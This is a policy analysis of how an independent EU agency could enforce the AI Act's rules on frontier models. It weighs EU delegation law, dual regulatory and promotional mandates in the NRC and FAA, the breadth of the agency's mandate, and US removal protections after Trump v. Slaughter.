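Bruegel sorts the Commission's powers under the digital laws into two groups. The powers to designate companies or models and to judge whether they have reduced systemic risks involve the most discretion. The powers to investigate, request information, test and find infringements are more technical. The wording of the AI Act mostly supports this division.

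When designating models, any agency could check whether a model's reported training computation exceeds the Act's threshold, but borderline cases are harder. The Commission decides on exemptions for models above the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using seven criteria that include the model's size, test results and number of users. The Act does not set weights for these criteria, so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

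Legislators who wanted an agency to designate models could set a minimum value for each criterion and specify how many criteria a model must meet. AMLA's selection of firms would be a precedent. Zenner and Koomen avoid the problem by leaving designation with the Commission. Either way, the Commission would have to keep the power to change the threshold, because the treaties allow legislators to delegate amendments of a law only to the Commission. An agency could still draft the change, as ESMA drafts technical standards for finance.

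The power to request information would be the easiest to transfer. The Act already requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The Office may ask only for what it needs to judge compliance. A court can check whether a request meets these conditions, so legislators would have to do little more than replace the Commission's name with the agency's.

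The power to evaluate models needs slightly more work. The Act allows evaluations when a provider's information is insufficient, which is a narrow ground, or to investigate systemic risks, which could justify testing almost any leading model. But an evaluation only produces findings and does not determine what anyone should do about them, so it would probably be enough for the law to require the agency to name the risk it is investigating, explain why documents alone are insufficient, and protect the provider's trade secrets. The Commission's August 2026 regulation on evaluations already sets out much of the procedure.

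### Judging risks, withdrawing models and fining

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify how much risk may remain. Suppose a model finds software flaws faster than most professionals. It would help hospitals repair their systems and criminals break into them. Estimating the size of each effect is a job for experts, but deciding how much extra crime to accept in return for better defences is a political question. That decision resembles the balancing that the Court would not leave to the SRB alone.

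The agency's first decisions would also be unusually influential. If it ruled that one developer's safeguards against cyberattacks were inadequate, every other developer would treat the ruling as the standard. Bruegel warns that an agency would breach the Meroni doctrine if its decisions set so much precedent that they resembled rulemaking.

For online platforms, Bruegel suggests that the Commission could make the final decision on the broad principles of risk reduction while an agency defined the metrics and audit standards. Something similar could work for AI. The Commission would decide which safeguards a model needs if it has certain abilities, and the agency would check whether a given model had those abilities and the required safeguards. This requires a measurable limit for each risk, and many risks have no agreed limit.

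For now, legislators could ask the agency a narrower question, such as whether a provider ran the required tests and kept to its published safety limits. A court can review the answer, but a provider that set itself lax limits would pass. Alternatively, legislators could copy the arrangement for the Single Resolution Board (SRB), in which the agency assesses the risk and the Commission can substitute its own judgment.

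The Act is least precise about when the Commission can use its strongest measure. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it simply finds this "necessary and appropriate". Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. Giving an agency such a loosely defined power would invite a legal challenge.

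The short-selling law is a better model. An agency could suspend an AI model if an evaluation or incident revealed a serious threat, the provider had failed to remove the threat, and no milder measure would work. The suspension would lapse after three months unless the agency renewed it. Permanent withdrawal might need the Commission's approval, since thousands of businesses may depend on a leading model and somebody has to weigh their losses against the danger. Approval can be quick, as the Banco Popular case shows, but it would give the Commission, and any foreign government putting pressure on it, a say when the agency's independence matters most.

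Fines need a tariff like ESMA's. The Act sets a maximum and requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Bruegel would count fining as a technical power if well-defined criteria limited the agency's discretion. The law could give separate ranges for a late notification, a missing incident report and a refusal to let the agency test a model. Even an exact tariff would not fully protect a fine for inadequate risk reduction, because the agency would first have to decide what was adequate.

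Pre-release licensing would require that decision for every frontier model. If legislators could write rules for AI as detailed as those for aircraft, an agency could issue licenses in its own name, as EASA does. Otherwise, the EMA's arrangement would be legally safer. The agency would examine the model and the Commission would sign the license, which would leave the final decision with politicians.

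### How large the legal risk is

Bruegel argues that the Meroni doctrine threatens the AI Act less than the Digital Markets Act. This is convincing for information requests, evaluations and fines for clear breaches, but less so for the duty to reduce systemic risks, as Bruegel partly concedes. Bruegel bases its legal argument on the 2014 judgment and on AMLA, and does not discuss the stricter 2024 ruling.

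Zenner and Koomen agree that the doctrine "does not block" an enforcement agency, as long as the law defines its powers technically and courts can review them. They still see a "constitutional tension" in a body with strong powers and little Commission oversight that answers ultimately to the courts. Their design would reduce this tension but not remove it. They cite Simoncini's criticism that judges have approved a gradual shift of power to agencies that should have been a democratic choice. In the long run, they want a treaty change, which all 27 member states would have to accept and ratify.

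The two assessments are compatible. Bruegel mainly considers whether the Court would strike down the agency, while Zenner and Koomen also consider whether the agency would be legitimate if the Court upheld it.

Simoncini expects agencies to face more strategic lawsuits as their role grows, and AI companies could afford to bring them. If an agency fined a developer €1 billion, the developer could argue both that it had obeyed the Act and that the agency had no legal power to judge it. If the second argument succeeded, the agency would lose that power over every other developer too. Legislators could state in the founding law that any power the Court took from the agency would return to the Commission, so that enforcement would continue while they amended the law.

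## How broad the mandate should be, and whether it should include promoting the industry

EU law limits an agency's discretion but leaves legislators largely free to choose its goals and the subjects it covers. They would have to decide whether it should help the AI industry grow as well as police it, and how much of the EU's digital law it should enforce. These decisions are separate, because legislators could include or omit a duty to help European developers catch up whether the agency enforced ten laws or oversaw only a dozen models.

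### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a dual mandate to encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. The AEC also developed nuclear weapons, and it devoted most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion.

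In 1961 the AEC put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but he reported to the same commissioners who were promoting nuclear power. The NRC recounts growing criticism during the decade that the rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator, perhaps because the public had little reason to trust a safety approval from the industry's promoter.

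President Ford signed the law abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), its work passed to two bodies that opened in January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and an energy research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, took over development.

The NRC no longer had a reactor programme to defend, but it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. After the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. An EU agency that took most of its staff from the European Commission might also inherit old habits.

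The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, but it is hard to tell how much safer it made reactors, because public opposition, the collapse in orders for new plants and the 1979 accident also changed nuclear regulation within a few years of the split.

### The FAA after the ValuJet crash

The FAA had a dual mandate from its creation in 1958, when Congress told it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said that the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, and the Transportation Secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to re-examine the mandate, according to Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

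That October, Congress passed a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate", which made safety and security the highest priorities but removed only some references to promotion and development. The House had also wanted to remove the promotional wording from the FAA Administrator's duties, but the negotiators chose the Senate's version, which added safety to those duties and left the rest unchanged. The U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* therefore still requires the Administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

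The negotiators' report, the House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), says they wanted to address any public perception of a conflict but intended no change in the FAA's "current organization or functions". The FAA still helps to run airport grants, air traffic control and aviation research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025).

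American airlines became much safer after the 1996 amendment, but it cannot explain much of the improvement if the FAA kept working as before. The amendment also did not prevent the failures in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA's record shows that a regulator with some promotional duties can oversee a very safe industry, which is evidence that a dual mandate does not necessarily prevent effective safety regulation.

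Aviation may be an unusually easy case, however. A crash kills the airline's own customers and frightens others away, so making air travel safer often promotes it too. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the victims may not be the developer's customers, and its sales may hardly suffer. A regulator that wanted the developer to grow would then have less reason to insist on safeguards.

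### The NRC's new mission

Fifty years after abolishing the AEC, Congress moved partway back towards the AEC's mandate. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed on 9 July 2024, gave the NRC a year to add to its mission statement a commitment to regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) describes this as the first expansion of the NRC's mission beyond public health and safety since 1974.

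The NRC adopted its new mission statement in January 2025. The old one said that the NRC regulated nuclear materials to give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". The new one says that the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*.

This is still a long way from the AEC's mandate. The Act, as quoted by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), requires the mission to remain consistent with adequate protection of the public. Hanson, then chair of the NRC, concluded in *Chair Hanson’s Views on SECY-24-0083* that Congress had changed neither the agency's independence nor its authority. Similarly, a town could require its food inspector to answer every application within two weeks without making her responsible for how many restaurants open.

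President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further. It told the NRC to rewrite its rules with a focus on "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy" for the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). *Executive Order 14300* also told the NRC to cut staff, and to decide within 18 months on new reactors and within one year on whether an existing reactor may keep running. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order tells the agency to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development", which sounds much like the AEC's old duty. But an executive order cannot change a statute, and a federal court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires.

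### What the NRC has done since the order

The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to finish its new rules. In February it dropped three proposed rules, one dating from 2007, on the security of spent fuel and of a deep underground repository. Its reasons included changed priorities under the executive order, according to *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026). In March it planned to publish 21 proposed rules by July, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the largest change to reactor licensing in a generation.

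The final rules began to appear in the autumn:

- On 22 October the NRC finalised what it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Applicants may now support their case with test data from reactors that the Energy and War Departments have used as demonstrations. They must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
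- On 30 October it changed the hearings in which opponents can contest a license. It aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in about six months, Newsroom America reported.
- On 12 November it announced a rule that narrows the work of its standing committee of outside safety experts to new designs and other significant safety issues. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

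The October rule on test data seems low-risk, because it saves applicants from repeating work without lowering the standard. Narrowing the committee's role is riskier, because outside experts are most useful when they find a problem in something everyone else considered routine, and they will now look at fewer routine cases.

It will take a long time to tell from accident statistics whether the reforms have made reactors less safe. Suppose the old rules allowed one serious accident in every 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the new ones doubled that risk. With 100 reactors, the country would go from one accident a century to two, on average. The chance of a decade without an accident would fall only from about 90% to 82%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the reforms were safe. A regulator of frontier AI would have the same difficulty with the rarest and most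 serious risks, and politicians who wanted it to move faster could point to the absence of a disaster.

### The Commission as promoter of European AI

The AI Office enforces the AI Act and also helps build up the European AI industry. It is preparing the European Frontier AI Initiative, whose stated aims are competitiveness, sovereignty and security. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes the project as a joint non-profit effort by France, Germany and the Commission to develop advanced models.

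In April 2026 the AI Office held a forum of experts to advise on the initiative, and in July it published a report summarizing the recommendations of more than 100 of them, including European AI developers and investors. The experts considered computing power and energy the most urgent priorities for the next two years, and some wanted public support for selected high-risk projects. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) says that the report is not the Commission's official position, but that the Office will rank the recommendations and work with others to carry them out.

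Two of the experts' points bear on enforcement. They asked for more legal certainty about using copyrighted material and personal data for training, and the Office enforces the Act's copyright duties. An official who has promised European developers an easier path may not want to begin with a strict reading of those duties. The experts also listed Europe's "regulatory strength" among the assets that could give it leverage in securing access to foreign models. They did not suggest dropping a case in return for access, but officials negotiating access to an American model have a reason to avoid restricting it.

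The same combination appeared in von der Leyen's annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2026. According to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), she called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place" and supported slowing the development of the most advanced models. She also said Europe could gain the most from frontier AI without developing it. A year earlier, she had described European AI as essential to Europe's future independence.

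The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists talks with the main frontier developers about pacing their work, followed by initiatives to spread industrial AI in health, transport, food, manufacturing, defence and space. The talks would presumably include OpenAI and Anthropic, which the AI Office is investigating.

The European Commission's conflict of interest differs from that of the AEC, which promoted the same American companies it regulated. The Commission wants European developers to catch up, which gives it a reason to be strict with American companies and lenient with Mistral. It also wants European hospitals and factories to use more AI, and many of them will depend on American models, so it has a reason to be lenient with American companies too. Nobody can predict which motive would prevail in a particular case. A company that received a large fine, or a competitor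 that saw a case dropped, could plausibly suspect either one.

The arguments for keeping the two jobs together are reasonable, but they are mainly reasons for Europe to do both jobs, rather than for one agency to do both. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier builds up across capabilities, talent and the ability to evaluate models. Engineers who have trained a large model probably know better where to look for its weaknesses. Von der Leyen argues that Europe will never get the benefits of AI without dealing with its risks, and on that view good enforcement helps the industry. An independent agency could borrow engineers from the Frontier AI Initiative and practise its tests on the initiative's models without being responsible for the initiative's success.

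No public evidence shows that the Office has been more lenient or stricter in a case to help European developers, and it has not yet decided any case against a model provider. The argument for separation therefore rests on incentives and on the AEC's history. That seems enough to keep promotion out of a new agency's mandate, because leaving promotion programmes with the Commission would have few drawbacks. It is a weaker reason to create an agency.

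### Ways to separate the two jobs

The Commission could move the Frontier AI Initiative to another of its departments without a new law. This would at least stop the same managers from being responsible for both regulating and promoting the industry. But both departments would still answer to the same commissioners, as the AEC's two staffs did after 1961.

An agency would allow a cleaner separation between regulating AI and promoting it, but not if it simply took over the AI Act, which has both purposes. Article 1 says that the Act is meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as well as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Legislators could rank these purposes in the agency's founding law, as they did in the EU regulation that governs EASA, which makes safety the principal objective and lists the performance of the aviation sector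 among its further aims. The FAA's experience suggests that a ranking does little if the regulator keeps its promotional programmes, so legislators should also leave those programmes with the Commission.

Legislators could usefully copy an idea from the ADVANCE Act and require an AI agency to meet deadlines and avoid needless burdens, without asking it to make the industry grow. EU law already forbids measures that go further than necessary, so the deadlines would probably matter more than the duty to avoid needless burdens. A missed deadline should not lead to automatic approval, because a developer with a weak case would then gain by delaying the review.

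### Models only, or all AI systems

An agency with the narrowest mandate would enforce only the rules on general-purpose models. It would have few companies to oversee, and its staff could specialise in testing models. But the safeguards are often in the product built around the model, so the agency would need another authority's help to check them. The AI Office now oversees both the model and the product when one company provides both, and a models-only agency would divide that oversight again.

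An agency with a much broader mandate would cover every AI system under the AI Act, including software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. The main argument for this is that national enforcement is uneven. Zenner and Koomen write that most member states lack the expertise to supervise companies under the Act. They point to data protection, where the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines in 2024, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each.

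These figures are only rough evidence, since countries differ in size and in the companies they host, and one large fine can matter more than a hundred small ones. Ireland has issued some of the largest data protection fines in Europe. Even if national enforcement is poor, an agency for frontier AI may not be the right remedy. Anyone checking diagnostic software needs to understand hospitals and medical devices, and national authorities already have some of that knowledge. Moving all of this work to one EU body would also multiply the number of companies it had to supervise, most of which do not develop frontier AI.

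### Adding platforms and data

Zenner and Koomen would instead combine AI with platforms and data in one mandate. They count 171 EU digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies with some role in carrying them out. A single service can fall under several of these laws. TikTok's recommendation system, for example, must comply with the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, data protection law and the EU's rules on audiovisual media, each with its own supervisors and timetable.

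The problem is less suited to a single agency than the large numbers make it look. The proposed agency would enforce parts of five laws, and enforcement of the other 166 would not change. Zenner and Koomen themselves leave out cybersecurity and telecoms because they think the existing bodies work well.

Their figures on companies are more persuasive. They estimate that of the 10 to 14 companies in their group for AI models and data, 8 to 10 also fall under at least one of the agency's other areas. One agency could ask such a company for a document once and use it in several cases. It could also handle a case like Grok's sexualised images on X as one problem, instead of dividing it between a chatbot team and a social network team.

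These are advocates' estimates, though. Two laws can also apply to the same company but involve different questions. For example, an investigator can't learn from the terms of Google's app store whether Gemini could help someone make a pathogen. The AI and platform teams have struggled to coordinate inside the Commission, and they could have the same trouble inside an agency. Zenner and Koomen would organise the agency's staff by type of problem instead of by law, which might help, but nobody has tested this in the EU.

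Separate regulators can also cooperate. In Britain, the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose plan for 2026–27 includes joint work on AI agents. The forum has no binding powers, so Zenner and Koomen regard a European version as only a first step. The lack of binding powers would matter less if one of the members were an AI agency with its own enforcement powers.

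Putting one board in charge of several laws would also expose the enforcement of each law to opponents of the others. If the same board decided cases about online speech and about dangerous models, a government that saw the speech cases as censorship could cut the budget for both.

### The danger of neglecting rare, severe risks

A broad agency might also give too little attention to the risks particular to frontier AI. Parents, politicians and consumer groups regularly complain about online platforms. An AI model that could help someone start an epidemic might prompt no complaints until somebody used it that way. Suppose an agency has ten spare investigators and receives 5,000 complaints about scams on social media. Its head would find it hard to justify to the Parliament assigning all ten to look for a danger that had never occurred.

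The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. If someone is rewarded for results in two tasks, but the results are easy to measure in only one, they will tend to neglect the other. The deadlines in Zenner and Koomen's plan could have this effect, because they apply to cases the agency has opened but not to testing models. A manager running late on a case would have a reason to take people away from testing.

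The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offers some historical support for the concern that an agency with several jobs will neglect safety regulation, which was the smallest of the AEC's three main jobs. But weapons and reactor development were expensive, so the AEC's budget does not prove that it neglected safety. The EU has never had a combined digital agency, so there is no direct evidence of how one would behave, but the risk of neglect is plausible and easy to guard against.

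Legislators who prefer a broad agency could reserve a minimum number of posts for frontier AI and make one board member responsible for it. They could require a fixed programme of model tests every year, whether or not anyone has complained. They could also require that fees from AI developers be spent only on AI work.

A safer starting point would be the AI Office's present responsibilities for general-purpose models and the systems their providers build on them. EASA grew this way, beginning in 2003 mainly with the safety and environmental approval of aircraft. Legislators added pilots and airline operations in 2008, then airports and air traffic control in 2009. Legislators could add platforms to an AI agency's mandate later, once the agency had shown that it could test a model and defend a decision in court.

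## Protection from dismissal in the United States, before and after Trump v. Slaughter

Even an agency with a sensible mandate may give in to politicians who can dismiss its leaders over an unwelcome decision. For most of the twentieth century, Congress guarded against this by protecting the leaders of many American regulators from dismissal, and the Supreme Court allowed it. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled that this protection is unconstitutional for one of the best-known commissions, and its reasoning threatens the protection at most of the others.

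### How Congress insulated the NRC

The NRC has the usual design, with five commissioners, staggered terms and a limit of three members from one party. The Senate must approve each of the President's nominees. One term ends every 30 June, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The NRC*. If nobody leaves early, a President who takes office in January therefore fills one seat each summer and has appointed a majority only by the third. The removal clause, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office as grounds for dismissal. Such clauses typically exclude dismissal over a difference in policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions*.

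Each of these rules would be weak alone. Suppose a President wants the NRC to license a reactor that three of its commissioners consider unsafe. If they had fixed terms but no removal protection, he could dismiss them immediately. If they were protected from removal but all their terms ended in the month he took office, he could nominate replacements. Under the statute as Congress wrote it, he would have to persuade one of the three or wait for a term to end.

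Presidents have always had other ways to influence the NRC. They choose its chair, and its budget needs White House approval. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, reports that new Presidents now routinely replace the chair with someone from their own party, and that commissioners increasingly resign early, which gives the President more seats to fill. It says both practices were rare before 2009. In December 2024 the Senate's Democratic majority approved Matthew Marzano on a narrow party-line vote, to stop Donald Trump from beginning his term with a majority on the commission.

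The head of the FAA has much less protection. The statute requires the Senate to approve the Administrator and sets a five-year term, but the President can dismiss him at any time. Chief Justice John Roberts explained in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that, without removal protection, a term limits how long an official may serve but doesn't guarantee a minimum.

### From Myers to Seila Law

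The Constitution explains how the President appoints senior officials, but it mentions removing them only in connection with impeachment. The Supreme Court addressed this gap in *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 law required the Senate's consent before a President could remove a postmaster, and President Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it. Chief Justice Taft sided with Wilson, reasoning that because the President must see that the laws are carried out, he must be able to remove the people who carry them out for him.

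Nine years later the Court allowed an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The FTC's statute listed the same three grounds for removal as the NRC's, and Roosevelt cited none of them in his dismissal letter. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It held that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power, because its work mostly resembled that of a legislature or a court.

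Congress used the exception often. Within weeks, the House of Representatives added removal protection to a bill creating a labour relations board and cited the case as its reason. Dozens of agencies, including the NRC, eventually had similar clauses.

From the 1980s the Court narrowed the exception. In 1988 it conceded that the FTC's powers would by then count as at least partly executive, but in the same case it upheld protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection, in which commissioners protected from dismissal supervised members of an accounting board who were also protected.

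*Seila Law* (2020) concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director was protected from dismissal. The Court held that the President must be able to dismiss the head of such an agency at will, but it did not change the rules for commissions with several members. Chief Justice Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission.

### Trump v. Slaughter

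In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which were bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court then overruled that case by six votes to three.

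Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single President. No President can carry out the laws alone, so officials use his power on his behalf. If the President could not dismiss them, Roberts argues, he would have to answer for decisions he did not control, and voters would not know whom to blame. Roberts finds the same view in the First Congress's debate of 1789, when James Madison argued that legislators had no right to reduce the President's power of removal.

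The FTC was an easy case for the majority. It writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues them in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Roberts considers all three powers executive. He also doubts that removal protection takes politics out of regulation, because an agency that depends less on the President tends to depend more on Congress.

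Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She accuses the majority of assuming what it had to prove: that "executive power" includes an unlimited power to dismiss officials. The English Parliament often restricted the Crown's power to remove officials, and she sees no sign that the framers wanted a President stronger than the king. Congress began protecting members of regulatory commissions in 1887, and Presidents of both parties signed such laws. Sotomayor accepts that officials should answer to the President, but she says the Constitution also values stability and impartial administration. In her view, Congress and the President should decide how to balance these aims for each agency.

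The two sides agree that the commissions were never fully independent. Roberts takes this as evidence that the promise of neutral, expert government was hollow. Sotomayor replies that the FTC's priorities changed under each of the last four Presidents, so Presidents had plenty of influence despite removal protection. Her description of how commissions worked seems the better one, and it fits the NRC too. But it could not have changed the result, because the majority thinks the Constitution has already struck the balance.

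She points out that a regulator's other safeguards depend on removal protection. A President who can dismiss commissioners at will can get round the limit on party membership by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term after a few months. When the Court ruled, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences. He wrote that Congress had let these agencies make rules and judge disputes, apparently on the assumption that the President would not control them. Now the President controls all of them. A company that has fallen out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but another might then ban one of its business practices.

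### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, while she challenged her dismissal. Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause".

In August 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, on social media of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the bank. Within half an hour Trump posted that she must resign, and five days later he fired her. No President had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111 years.

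The Court decided the case mainly on procedure. A governor is entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so before being dismissed. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet this standard. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, added that the cause must be substantial. A court should ask whether the alleged misconduct shows that the governor is unfit for the job, or whether the President merely wants someone more agreeable. A court may also keep the governor in office while it decides, since otherwise a President could remove a governor for years on a weak pretext.

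The administration had not disputed that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal. Justice Clarence Thomas did dispute it, so the majority responded with historical precedents. In 1791 the first Congress created a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. The President could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors of its successor, founded in 1816. Roberts wrote that the founding generation feared politicians would manipulate the currency, and that the Federal Reserve continues the arrangement they chose.

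This distinction is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve also enforces rules against private companies and, as Sotomayor points out, can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. If any official who uses executive power must be removable at will, a history of independent banks does not obviously exempt the Fed's governors. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter* and against Cook, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities.

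The exception is also narrow. Roberts noted that it might not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy, so Congress could not count on protecting an AI regulator by placing it inside the central bank. Cook's own position is not secure either. Trump may try again to dismiss her, using a proper procedure, and future Presidents can dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully than he did, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026).

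### Which other agencies the ruling affects

In *Slaughter*, the Court decided only that the President may dismiss members of the FTC at will. Other agencies' statutes still contain removal clauses, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes them as on "precarious legal footing". The majority wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, and that is most of what regulators do.

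The NRC's dismissal clause would be difficult to defend. It uses the same words as the FTC's. The NRC also issues binding rules, grants and refuses licenses, and can order a company to shut down a reactor. Sotomayor lists the NRC among the agencies now likely to come under the President's control. A court that struck down the clause would probably leave the rest of the statute in place, as the Supreme Court has done before, so the NRC would keep its powers, its five seats and its limit on party membership.

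The Court left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, and it did not discuss junior officials whom agency heads appoint. It also said that some functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch might be exempt. The Congressional Research Service expects future cases to depend partly on whether an agency resembles something from the country's first decades. That helps a central bank, but not a regulator of reactors, aircraft or AI, because no such regulators existed then. If Congress created an AI commission today, the President could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

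### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

The change affected the NRC a year before the ruling. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep a member of the National Labor Relations Board out of office while her case continued, which suggested that *Humphrey's Executor* would not stand. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the NRC and its former chair.

The Breakthrough Institute called Hanson's dismissal unprecedented and noted that Trump gave no cause. A White House spokesperson said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership*. Democrats in Congress called the dismissal illegal. The text of the statute supported them, since the spokesperson's explanation amounts to a disagreement over policy, which is not one of the three permitted grounds. After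 *Slaughter*, the statute would probably not have protected Hanson from dismissal.

He was one of dozens of officials with similar protection whom Trump has removed since January 2025. Members of at least eight agencies have sued. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) mentions the dismissal of Democrats from the bodies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

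There is no public evidence that the NRC has since approved a reactor it would otherwise have refused. The effect of a dismissal is hard to observe because it falls mainly on the people who remain. A commissioner who doubts a popular project now knows that she could be dismissed for voting against it. She may vote the same way regardless, but outsiders cannot tell whether the risk influenced her.

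### White House review of agency rules

A President can also control a regulator without dismissing anyone. Since 1981, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in the White House has reviewed the most economically significant rules that government departments propose. Presidents had exempted the independent commissions from this review. In February 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended it to many of them, as Gorsuch notes in his opinion.

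The NRC's rules now need approval from a White House office, including the rules that Trump ordered in May 2025 to be rewritten, according to the Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*. If the commission's engineers wanted every new reactor to have a second backup cooling system, they would have to convince the commissioners and then the White House office, whose main concern is whether a rule's benefits justify its cost.

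Some review of this kind is reasonable, because a safety agency can easily overlook the costs it imposes, as critics of the NRC have long complained, and economists outside the agency may notice them. But the reviewing office can also delay a rule because a favoured company dislikes it. When commissioners had removal protection, they could have refused to change the rule and left the President to decide whether to challenge them publicly, but now he can replace them.

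The agencies' staff have also become easier to dismiss. Most federal employees have legal protection against dismissal, but those in policy-making posts do not. Gorsuch cites a 2026 regulation that places tens of thousands more posts in that category, at both independent agencies and departments. For a technical regulator, this may matter as much as the commissioners' own exposure to dismissal, because commissioners rely on what their engineers tell them.

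### What Congress can still use

Congress retains several ways to limit a President's influence over a commission, most of which the Congressional Research Service sets out in its paper on *Slaughter*:

- **Senate consent.** The Senate can refuse a nominee it considers too compliant, and Congress could require its consent for more junior posts.
- **Quorums.** Congress can forbid a commission to act unless a minimum number of members is present. Some commissions already have such a rule.
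- **Supermajority votes.** On a commission of five with at most three members from one party, a rule requiring four votes would force the President's side to win over someone else.
- **Procedure.** Laws already require agencies to follow set steps when they make rules and decide cases, and Congress could add more.
- **Powers and money.** Congress can take powers back, divide an agency or cut its budget.

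The voting rules can partly replace removal protection. If the President dismissed both opposition members of that five-member commission, the remaining three could not reach the required four votes, and he would need the Senate to approve a replacement before the commission could act. He could still nominate someone who belonged to no party, or to the other party in name only.

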